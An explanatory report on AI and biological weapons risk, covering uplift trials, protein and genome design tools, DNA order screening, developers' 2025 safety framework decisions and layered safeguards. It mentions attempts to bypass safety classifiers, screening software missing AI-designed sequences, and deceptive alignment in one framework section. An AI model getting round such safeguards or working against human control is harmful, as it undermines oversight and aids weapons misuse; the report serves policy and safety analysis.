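The study reports a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect. Even the lower end of the interval for the odds ratio is well above 1.

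On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. Their score with AI was above the experts' average of 22.1% but well below o3's score alone, which suggests that a novice using a model can give worse answers than the model would by itself.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two February studies the most rigorous attempts yet to base assessments of this risk on experiments. Their findings are compatible, because a person who needs a correct written answer can copy it from the model, whereas a person at a laboratory bench also has to recognise the right answer and carry it out by hand.

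Anthropic continued its written trials with newer models and biologists who had doctorates. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. The ratio of about 2.5 is the same as in the Opus 4 trial, but the participants and task were different, so the two ratios don't show a trend. Comparing models within the virology trial is more useful. People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, while those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

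The 2026 evidence therefore supports "substantial" uplift for written and computer-based work, where the effects were much larger than in the 2024 trials, but not for laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues limited the word to proxy tasks in one passage, but elsewhere they wrote more broadly of "substantially more weapons development assistance" than the internet gives. Making a weapon includes laboratory work, and the larger study they called for found at most a modest benefit there.

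### Whether expertise and materials still stop people

Bengio and colleagues cite several sceptics who think that materials and practical work still hold novices back more than a lack of information does. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak, with no good evidence that the models of the time posed an immediate risk. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) made a related argument, that weapons programmes depend on expertise and organisation, so having the right documents helps a group only a little.

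The organisational obstacles in this argument are probably the hardest for AI to overcome. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but it cannot provide trustworthy colleagues or keep a secret group working together for months. None of the trials tests this, because Active Site's participants worked alone in a laboratory that other people had built and stocked.

By contrast, Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that safety assessments exaggerate the need for tacit knowledge, much of which people can put into words. Anthropic adds that a model, unlike a website, can answer questions as problems come up, and that cheaper and more standardised supplies have already weakened some material barriers. It accepts that an attack of this kind is unlikely, and bases its case for precautions largely on how severe one could be.

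The laboratory results partly support both sides. Only 9 of 153 people completed the core tasks, even though they had equipment and supplies that an attacker would need to find, which favours the sceptics. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at one task that experts had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Together with Anthropic's pilot, this suggests that some hands-on skills are easier to learn alone than specialists tend to think. The main difficulty seems to be getting every part of a long process right, rather than mastering any single skill.

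The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) argues that companies' tests are not strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make weapons, because the tests do not measure the physical barriers. It still calls Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 justified. Someone can think that AI probably does not enable amateurs to make weapons and still want safeguards in case it does, if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm.

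### Novices or trained people

Most of the trials recruited novices, but AI might matter more for people who already have training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that trained people will reach dangerous abilities first because they start much closer to them. If so, trials of novices provide poor early warning, since they could keep finding little effect while the risk from trained people grew. Trained people can also spot a model's mistakes, which Active Site's participants struggled to do.

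The argument for worrying about novices is that there are far more of them than trained people, so a small increase in each one's chance of success could add up. Suppose ten trained people tried to carry out an attack and AI raised each one's chance of success from 10% to 15%. The expected number of successes would rise by 0.5. It would rise by the same amount if 1,000 novices tried and AI raised each one's chance from 0.01% to 0.06%, even though that is a sixfold increase. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try and how likely they are to succeed, and no trial measures either.

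Few trials directly compare how much AI helps experts and novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy and students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, so the gap may reflect the model rather than their training. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on one laboratory task, but all their participants were near-beginners.

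By mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of AI assistance for trained biologists. GovAI recommends that researchers begin piloting such studies now because they will be substantially harder to design. An expert's normal work is difficult to turn into a short exercise, and a realistic proxy task would come closer to the research that these studies exclude for legal reasons and as a precaution.

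Anthropic said in 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain", WDBO reported. According to a later article about the company's risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thinks its models may now give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but cannot replace scarce human expertise.

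## AI tools that design proteins and genomes

Biological AI tools are models that predict or design molecules and genomes. Trained biologists are best placed to use them, but most uplift trials have left biologists out. In 2025, researchers used one family of these models to produce working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the work as evidence that such models can design new pathogens. Very few biological AI tools have any safeguards, so much of the protection against misuse depends on the companies that make DNA to order.

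### How the tools differ from chatbots

Chatbots learn mainly from text and give biologists explanations and advice. Biological AI tools instead learn from data such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and they produce predictions or designs, such as the sequence of a new protein. Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) compare the genome model Evo to autocomplete in *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. Given a stretch of DNA, Evo generates new sequences that are more likely to have related functions.

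These tools mainly extend what skilled people can do, because a design is of little use to someone who cannot judge it, have it made and test it. Much of the worry about chatbots, by contrast, concerns novices. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the tools may pose a greater risk than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. Even *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review, recommends paying attention to models built specifically for biology.

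The tools are also much cheaper to build than leading chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in April 2026, the largest training runs for biology-specific models use about a hundredth of the computing power of frontier AI training. Universities produce most of the publicly documented models. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that limits on hardware exports may therefore have little effect on these models. Existing AI safety rules also focus on what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, so they are poorly suited to models that produce molecular designs.

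Bengio and colleagues count biological models as general-purpose AI if they can predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules. A model trained to predict protein structures, for example, can also help predict how proteins interact or where a small molecule will bind. This definition stretches the usual meaning of "general-purpose", since all of these tasks belong to molecular biology. The authors also discuss narrower tools, which fall outside the definition, because general-purpose AI agents can now operate them.

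### AI agents that operate the tools

Many design tools require programming skill and some knowledge of what to ask for. An AI agent can take a request in plain language, run the tool, read the results and try again. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to speed up protein research by automating this cycle.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry consortium Frontier Model Forum, examines the risks of combining the two. Experts told the Forum that frontier AI could substantially reduce the expertise people need to use advanced biological capabilities, partly by providing instructions and troubleshooting. The Belfer Center at Harvard likewise considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk. These are informed judgements, and neither organisation measured the effect.

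In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Anthropic does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model. The result is strong evidence that a general-purpose model can do specialist design work, but weaker evidence that a novice could use it to do the same.

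Designing a protein is computer work, and AI helped novices most with that kind of work in the uplift trials. Someone still has to make the protein and test whether it works.

### The AI-designed viruses

In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites their September 2025 preprint, and *Science* published the work in August 2026.

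Sixteen phages worked in laboratory tests, some better than others. Imaging confirmed that one used a DNA-packaging protein only distantly related to the usual one, so the model had done more than make trivial changes to a known virus. King and colleagues describe this as the first generative design of complete phage genomes. Earlier biological design work had mostly focused on single genes or small groups of genes. A whole genome is harder to design because its parts depend on one another, and one mutation can stop even a very simple virus from working.

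Bengio and colleagues write that the model generated a modified virus "from scratch", which slightly overstates the result because King and colleagues used a well-studied phage, ΦX174, as their template. They did not design a virus that infects people, animals or plants, and their success with one kind of phage does not show that the method would work for such viruses.

It is also unclear how much of the achievement is due to the AI. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but objected that the study lacked explicit baselines. If a much simpler method, starting from the same template, had also produced a dozen working phages, the result would reflect the template and the careful testing more than what the model had learned about genomes.

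*From prompts to genomes*, published in October 2026, accepts that designing genomes with AI is increasingly plausible but warns that a realistic-looking sequence may not work. A working genome must replicate and regulate its genes, and a viral genome must also fit inside the virus's shell and suit its host. Laboratory testing is therefore still necessary, and it takes skill, equipment and time.

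King (2025) explained that the team chose phages partly because they are safe to test. As a precaution, Evo's developers had also excluded pathogen data from its training. The study is therefore poor evidence either that Evo could design a virus dangerous to people or that a model trained on different data could not.

Bengio and colleagues go further elsewhere, writing that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. The US National Academies were more cautious in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), finding that biological models still had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Both statements could be true, because generating a candidate is easier than predicting what it will do.

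### How many tools cause concern

The phage study covers one family of models. Bengio and colleagues also cite two broader surveys, but readers can easily misunderstand what the surveys' percentages measure.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in 2025. Their researchers collected 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, mostly by searching the literature. They narrowed these to 367 with potentially leading capabilities and then to 57, chosen to cover a range of tasks, tool types and abilities relevant to misuse. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability.

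RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. This is the 23% that Bengio and colleagues cite. Another 15 were "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The second figure, 61.5%, is a share of the 13 Red tools, so eight tools, or 14% of the 57, were both of high concern and fully open source.

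The 57 tools were a non-random selection from 1,131, so the 23% rated Red cannot be applied to biological tools as a whole. Availability also counted towards a tool's score, so an open tool was more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. This partly explains the high share of open-source tools among the 13 rated Red.

A Red rating also does not mean that anyone has shown a tool to be dangerous in practice. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the Index does not name the 57 tools. This is a reasonable precaution, since a public list of the most worrying tools would help people who want to misuse them.

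The other survey, by the research group Epoch AI, looked at safeguards. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported on more than 360 models (Bengio and colleagues give the number as 375). They prioritized recent models notable for their capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% of the models, or roughly ten, had any safeguard. Villalobos and Atanasov defined safeguards broadly, to include filtering of training data, risk evaluations, refusal of requests and limits on access.

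Many of the other models may not need a safeguard. The survey covered biological models in general, whereas the Index focused on those that could do harm. Neither figure shows how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards, which a policymaker would most want to know.

Epoch AI repeated the survey in 2026 with 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found that 3.2% had a documented safeguard, but more than half of those were leading language models. Among the other models, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. The results of the two surveys cannot be used to show a trend, because the surveys selected models differently and the second counted risk evaluations separately.

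Epoch AI used language models to search the papers, then manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard. The manual check would have removed false reports of safeguards but not found ones the models had missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Safeguards would still be rare even if the share were several times higher.

### Excluding data and restricting access

Developers can leave sensitive data out of a model's training. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Epoch AI found this approach in about a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards, or only around six models.

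An advantage of excluding data is that nobody has to monitor users. But if a developer releases the model's weights, other people can train it further, and Epoch AI warns that a model with a safeguard may still be able to do harm. Axios reports on a newer proposal, a RAND roadmap from August 2026, that would give only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. This could work for unpublished data, but it would do little about data that is already widely available.

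A developer can also restrict who uses the finished model. Google DeepMind, for instance, limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. In *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, proposes a general scheme for "managed access". Developers would assign their tools to risk levels, offer different tiers of access and verify that users are legitimate.

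Bengio and colleagues state that most biological AI tools are open-weight, but Epoch AI's 2026 survey found open weights for only about 23% of models. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because about 58% of the models came with public code for running them and 46% with public training data. Only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface that the developer could control. Small models are also cheap enough that another laboratory may be able to rebuild one from a published description.

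### Screening DNA orders

To turn a design into a molecule, most laboratories order DNA from a specialist company. The company can compare each order with sequences known to be of concern and investigate any match. Unlike the other controls, this screening does not depend on which tool produced the design or whether the tool's developer took precautions.

Wittmann and colleagues, including researchers at Microsoft, tested this safeguard in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in *Science* in 2025. They found that existing screening software missed some AI-generated sequences it should have caught, which led to better detection methods. A secondary summary, EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, puts detection after the update at about 97% but calls it incomplete.

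The 97% figure comes from test sequences, not real orders or real attackers. A missed sequence might not produce a working molecule, because AI-generated designs often fail. Still, a small miss rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying than against a careless customer. The study's most encouraging result is that updating software companies already use could reduce the weakness without restricting any design tool.

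In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidelines relevant to protein design and found that none created an enforceable requirement at the point where a model generates a design. The closest American measures apply only when someone buys or orders synthetic DNA. President Trump revoked an earlier order on AI that had directed agencies to develop screening standards, and a later order required the government to revise or replace its 2024 screening framework. Manlangit and colleagues did this work at a hackathon without independent legal review, so their findings are preliminary.

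A rule that applies only when someone orders DNA may be reasonable, since a design starts to become a physical object at that point. But it makes protection depend mostly on one safeguard. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends that checks before synthesis also cover metadata and audit logs, which could give a company more information than the sequence alone.

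### Whether to restrict open tools

The main argument for restricting the most capable tools is that open release is irreversible. The Index suggests that restrictions could be narrow, because only eight of the 57 leading tools were both of high concern and fully open source.

However, the same abilities have medical uses. King and colleagues chose phages partly because phages may help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Tools that predict how a virus might change can help vaccine developers prepare, and a model trained without data on human viruses will probably be less useful to them. Access checks would also burden the university groups that build most of the tools, since they have little staff time for vetting users.

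Restricting a few widely used models could bring both large benefits and large harms. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its dataset were adapted from an existing one, 58 of them from a single family of protein models. Safeguards built into such a family might carry over to many later tools, but closing it off would disrupt much ordinary research. Developers in 24 countries produced the 57 tools in the Index, so restrictions by one government could slow its own scientists while similar tools remained available elsewhere.

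Managed access is the obvious compromise, but it depends on telling legitimate users from dangerous ones. That is difficult when the worrying request comes from a scientist, because proof that someone works in a laboratory would not show what they intend to do there. According to NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report described several cases in which researchers tried to use the company's models for biological work with possible harmful applications.

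Current evidence supports restricting a small number of tools before release much more strongly than it supports restricting biological AI in general. Developers would first need to know which tools those are, but only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 survey had a documented risk assessment. RAND is building a public observatory to track new tools and a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own. The available evidence will limit how accurate those estimates are, and *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do and how quickly that is changing.

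## Three developers' decisions in 2025 to add biological safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra biological safeguards, although none had shown that its models were dangerous enough to need them. The companies' documents support the view of Bengio and colleagues that these were precautions, but the evidence varied considerably between models. OpenAI added the safeguards to GPT-5 mainly to prepare for later versions.

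### How a framework leads to a release decision

A frontier safety framework usually starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they might do it and where AI could help them. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The developer then tests each new model for signs that it has reached the threshold and uses the results to decide which protections it needs before release.

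OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model with "High" capability could help a novice create a known threat. A model with "Critical" capability could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do the whole job without human intervention if someone connected it to the right equipment. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

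Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold by using knowledge tests, proxy tasks and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. These tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming one, so a framework is easy to apply while models are weak and much harder to apply once they begin to pass the tests.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had rules that could require them to act before they knew whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic must apply stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not established that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with a separate alert threshold to flag models that may be getting close to the actual threshold.

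### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires this level for models that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background.

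Anthropic had begun planning for this before it tested Opus 4. It had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but that model had improved on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It decided to apply the protections to its next frontier model whether or not that model reached the threshold, partly to have them ready before they became necessary and partly to practice running them.

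The test results then gave Anthropic more reason for caution. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers virology tasks, knowledge questions and the written planning trial, in which the measured uplift was just below the limit Anthropic had set in advance.

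Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, found smaller gains, and released it with only ordinary protections. This is some evidence that the company was responding to differences between models rather than attaching a warning to every new product.

Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed Level 3 protections, although it did rule out the need for Level 4. It called its decision to apply them precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But its own policy required Level 3 because it had not established that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.

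Anthropic's new protections included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and slower monitoring to look for misuse the classifiers missed. The company also offered rewards to outsiders who found serious weaknesses, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. The weights are so large that copying them would then take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers.

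### ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks, on 17 July 2025. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. A month earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach that level.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. This baseline is sensible because, if it included the latest chatbots, each company could argue that its model added little to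 what competitors already offered, even as all the models became more dangerous.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT Agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median scientist with a doctorate. SecureBio tested it independently and found it roughly level with o3 on tasks that did not depend on combining many sources, but better at searching the scientific literature. It correctly answered four of ten very hard literature-search questions, while o3 averaged 1.5.

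OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The specialists thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that they thought could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This supports the view that trained people may gain more from AI than novices, though it rests on the opinions of seven people.

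In another test, people with technical backgrounds outside biology took two written quizzes on biological weapons, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with the system and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the system and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the results are fairly good evidence against one. However, the participants used a version with safeguards, so the study did not measure how much the model could have helped without them.

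OpenAI added safeguards because small improvements had accumulated. Its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and ChatGPT Agent was slightly better. A company that only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last could cross the threshold without noticing a large change. This is a good argument for caution, but it does not help establish which model crossed the threshold.

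The decision about GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, had less to do with test results. In the August 2025 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model remained "on the cusp" of the threshold. The company treated it as High mainly to prepare for later updates. SecureBio found that GPT-5 Thinking performed similarly to o3. It scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 42.0% for o3, and did somewhat worse on questions about human pathogens but slightly better on World-Class Biology.

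OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 without treating it as High, so two models with very similar biological abilities received different classifications within four months. The label "High" shows which safeguards OpenAI decided to apply, but it does not reliably show which of its models was more dangerous.

For both releases, OpenAI trained the models to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on sensitive dual-use topics. Automated monitors checked all conversations and could block answers. The company could ban users who sought dangerous help and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. GPT-5 Thinking was the first High model that other companies could build into their own products. OpenAI let those companies identify which user had sent a request, so that OpenAI could block one person without cutting off a whole service.

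OpenAI's threshold refers to novices, but specialists who worked on its threat model were also concerned about AI helping experts. The company designed its safeguards to address both groups.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the relevant one if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with dual-use scientific procedures, making that actor substantially more able to cause a mass-casualty event than someone who does not use generative AI.

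According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, the model had reached the alert threshold. Without more tests, the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the Critical Capability Level.

Deep Think outscored Google DeepMind's earlier models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry benchmark the company reported. The company gave these scores limited weight because it considers the knowledge they measure necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. Specialists found Deep Think's written answers often more detailed and sometimes more accurate than those of earlier models, but the model did not consistently help with all of the most difficult steps.

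The most important evidence came from red-teaming by eight experts inside the company and seven outside it. They worked through what an attacker with few resources would need to do, then estimated how much the model would improve the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They concluded that the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process.

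These estimates are useful but uncertain. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack would be to succeed without the model, and any estimate of improvement depends on that baseline. Substantial help with some steps may also make little difference if the attacker still fails at another. Independent testers found that the model gave some usable technical help but also made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes also seem to have limited the novices in the Active Site trial.

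Google DeepMind released Deep Think with measures to stop dangerous answers, limits on each person's use, and monitoring by software and human reviewers. Reviewers could disable the accounts of people who seriously misused the model. The company's security already met the level its framework required. Before the launch, Google DeepMind also prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the protections make the risk acceptable.

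### What "could not rule out" commits a company to

The phrase matters most at Anthropic, which must add stronger protections if it has any doubt that a model is safely below the threshold. It can remove them only after resolving that doubt. Google DeepMind also acted before it had a final answer, because of its alert threshold.

OpenAI's statement that it lacked "definitive evidence" is a weaker justification for safeguards, because the same could be true of a model that nobody considers dangerous. The decision depends on how close OpenAI thinks a model is to the threshold, and its different treatment of o3 and GPT-5 shows how much room for judgement this leaves.

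In each case, the framework led to a release with added safeguards, many of which the companies had prepared in advance. The decisions are therefore good evidence that frameworks can lead developers to spend money on protection. Because none of the companies had to keep its model off the market, the decisions do not show whether a developer would cancel a valuable product.

All three companies made the final decision themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which senior management can approve or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case for Deep Think and made decisions about its release. Anthropic decided whether Opus 4 needed the company's Level 3 protections.

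Outside organizations contributed evidence but had no veto. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested OpenAI's safeguards before release. Independent groups tested Deep Think, but they had only interim results when Google DeepMind published the model card. Anthropic (2025) later tried a more formal review in a pilot that did not cover biological misuse. In it, METR assessed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4 might cause harm by acting against its developer's intentions.

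Few governments are equipped to do this checking themselves. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most had made reasonable progress setting up institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying that companies comply with rules. The assessment used public information, so it may have missed confidential government work.

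### The case for precaution and the objections

A developer does not need to think its model is probably dangerous to justify adding safeguards. If it believes there is a one in ten chance that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth adding if the harm they would prevent in that case is more than ten times their cost. With a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a much smaller chance could be enough.

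Waiting for certainty also creates practical problems. Anthropic found that as models get closer to the threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have passed it, so a developer that waited to be sure might have to delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one without safeguards. Safeguards need testing and repair, which is easier before anyone's safety depends on them. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers take the same approach.

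The most obvious objection is that the companies write the thresholds, run the tests and interpret the results. The thresholds rely on vague words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "substantial", and do not specify how many novices a model must help, or by how much. A company can also change its rules. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, three months before it first applied the High safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release models above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, or even a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

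Part of that change is reasonable, because High now describes what a model could do without safeguards, and a High model with good safeguards need not be very dangerous in practice. The provision about competitors is more troubling. A second dangerous model may add less risk than the first, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a vague public threshold is better than none, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. For example, outsiders can see the contrast between o3 and GPT-5 only because OpenAI published both its threshold and its test results. It is also mildly reassuring that the three companies' thresholds are similar, though the companies did not arrive at them independently. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks.

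Critics also object that companies choose what to disclose. All three withheld parts of their threat models, and OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on safeguards. The risk of helping attackers justifies some of this secrecy, but it does not excuse ordinary delays. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that OpenAI had published its safety document for another product, Deep Research, weeks late. An independent body could still check a company's reasoning confidentially, as in the STREAM standard.

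Commercial motives could distort the decisions in either direction. Warning that a model may be dangerous also advertises its capability. But safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users, which gives companies a reason to place a model just below the threshold. The published evidence doesn't clearly fit either motive. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was no better than o3 on many biological tests, which would do little to promote the model, and still applied the more expensive classification. That makes a purely promotional explanation less likely, but it doesn't show how the company would decide if the safeguards threatened a major launch.

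### Changes since 2025

By the time Google DeepMind reported on its later model Gemini 3 Pro, its framework had added harmful manipulation as a main area of risk. Deceptive alignment, in which a model secretly works against human control, was no longer one of the four main areas, and the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The framework kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the system of Critical Capability Levels.

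Anthropic's uncertainty has shifted from whether a model could help people with basic scientific training to whether it could help sophisticated users.

OpenAI has applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks, at the higher of its two thresholds. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

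This response was narrower than the one the 2025 framework requires for a model at the Critical level, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI may have considered its new controls adequate, or it may have thought the rule did not apply while the model's status was uncertain. The difference matters more here than in the 2025 biological decisions, because a "could not rule out" finding now determines whether development continues, not just which filters a product has.

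Bengio and colleagues noted that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

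Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further on outside checking by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Audits could reveal whether a company followed its own framework, which outsiders could only partly judge in 2025. But a duty to publish a framework does not determine how much help to a novice is too much, and a company could comply fully with a threshold it had set too high.

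## How safeguards against biological misuse work and where they fall short

AI companies use several layers of safeguards against biological misuse because no single layer is reliable. Classifiers have the best published measurements. In a 2025 test, they cut the success rate of attempts to get chemical weapons information from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But classifiers, like most of the other layers, work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, so they do not restrict the use of open-weight models. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed models.

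GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan and colleagues, August 2026) identifies five practices that developers currently use. Developers change the model itself by filtering its training data and training it further to behave safely. They limit how people use it through monitoring and access control. Evaluations before release help them decide which protections the model needs and on what conditions to release it.

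### What happens to a dangerous request

If someone asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, an input classifier can block the request before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model may refuse because of its training. If it starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text as it appears and can cut it off partway. Monitoring may later detect misuse that the other layers missed, and the company can then close the person's account.

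Models learn to refuse harmful requests after their initial training. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Developers also use adversarial training: they collect attempts to get harmful answers and train the model to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues point out that this method needs specific examples of failure, so developers have to keep updating their models as people find new weaknesses.

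Unlike a check on a single answer, monitoring can take in a person's behaviour over many conversations. It also gives companies evidence they can act on. NTI reports that Anthropic disrupted every case of attempted biological misuse described in its September 2026 threat intelligence report, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. This is good evidence that monitoring catches some misuse, but little evidence of what proportion it catches, because a company cannot report cases it never noticed. Monitoring also cannot take back an answer that someone has already read.

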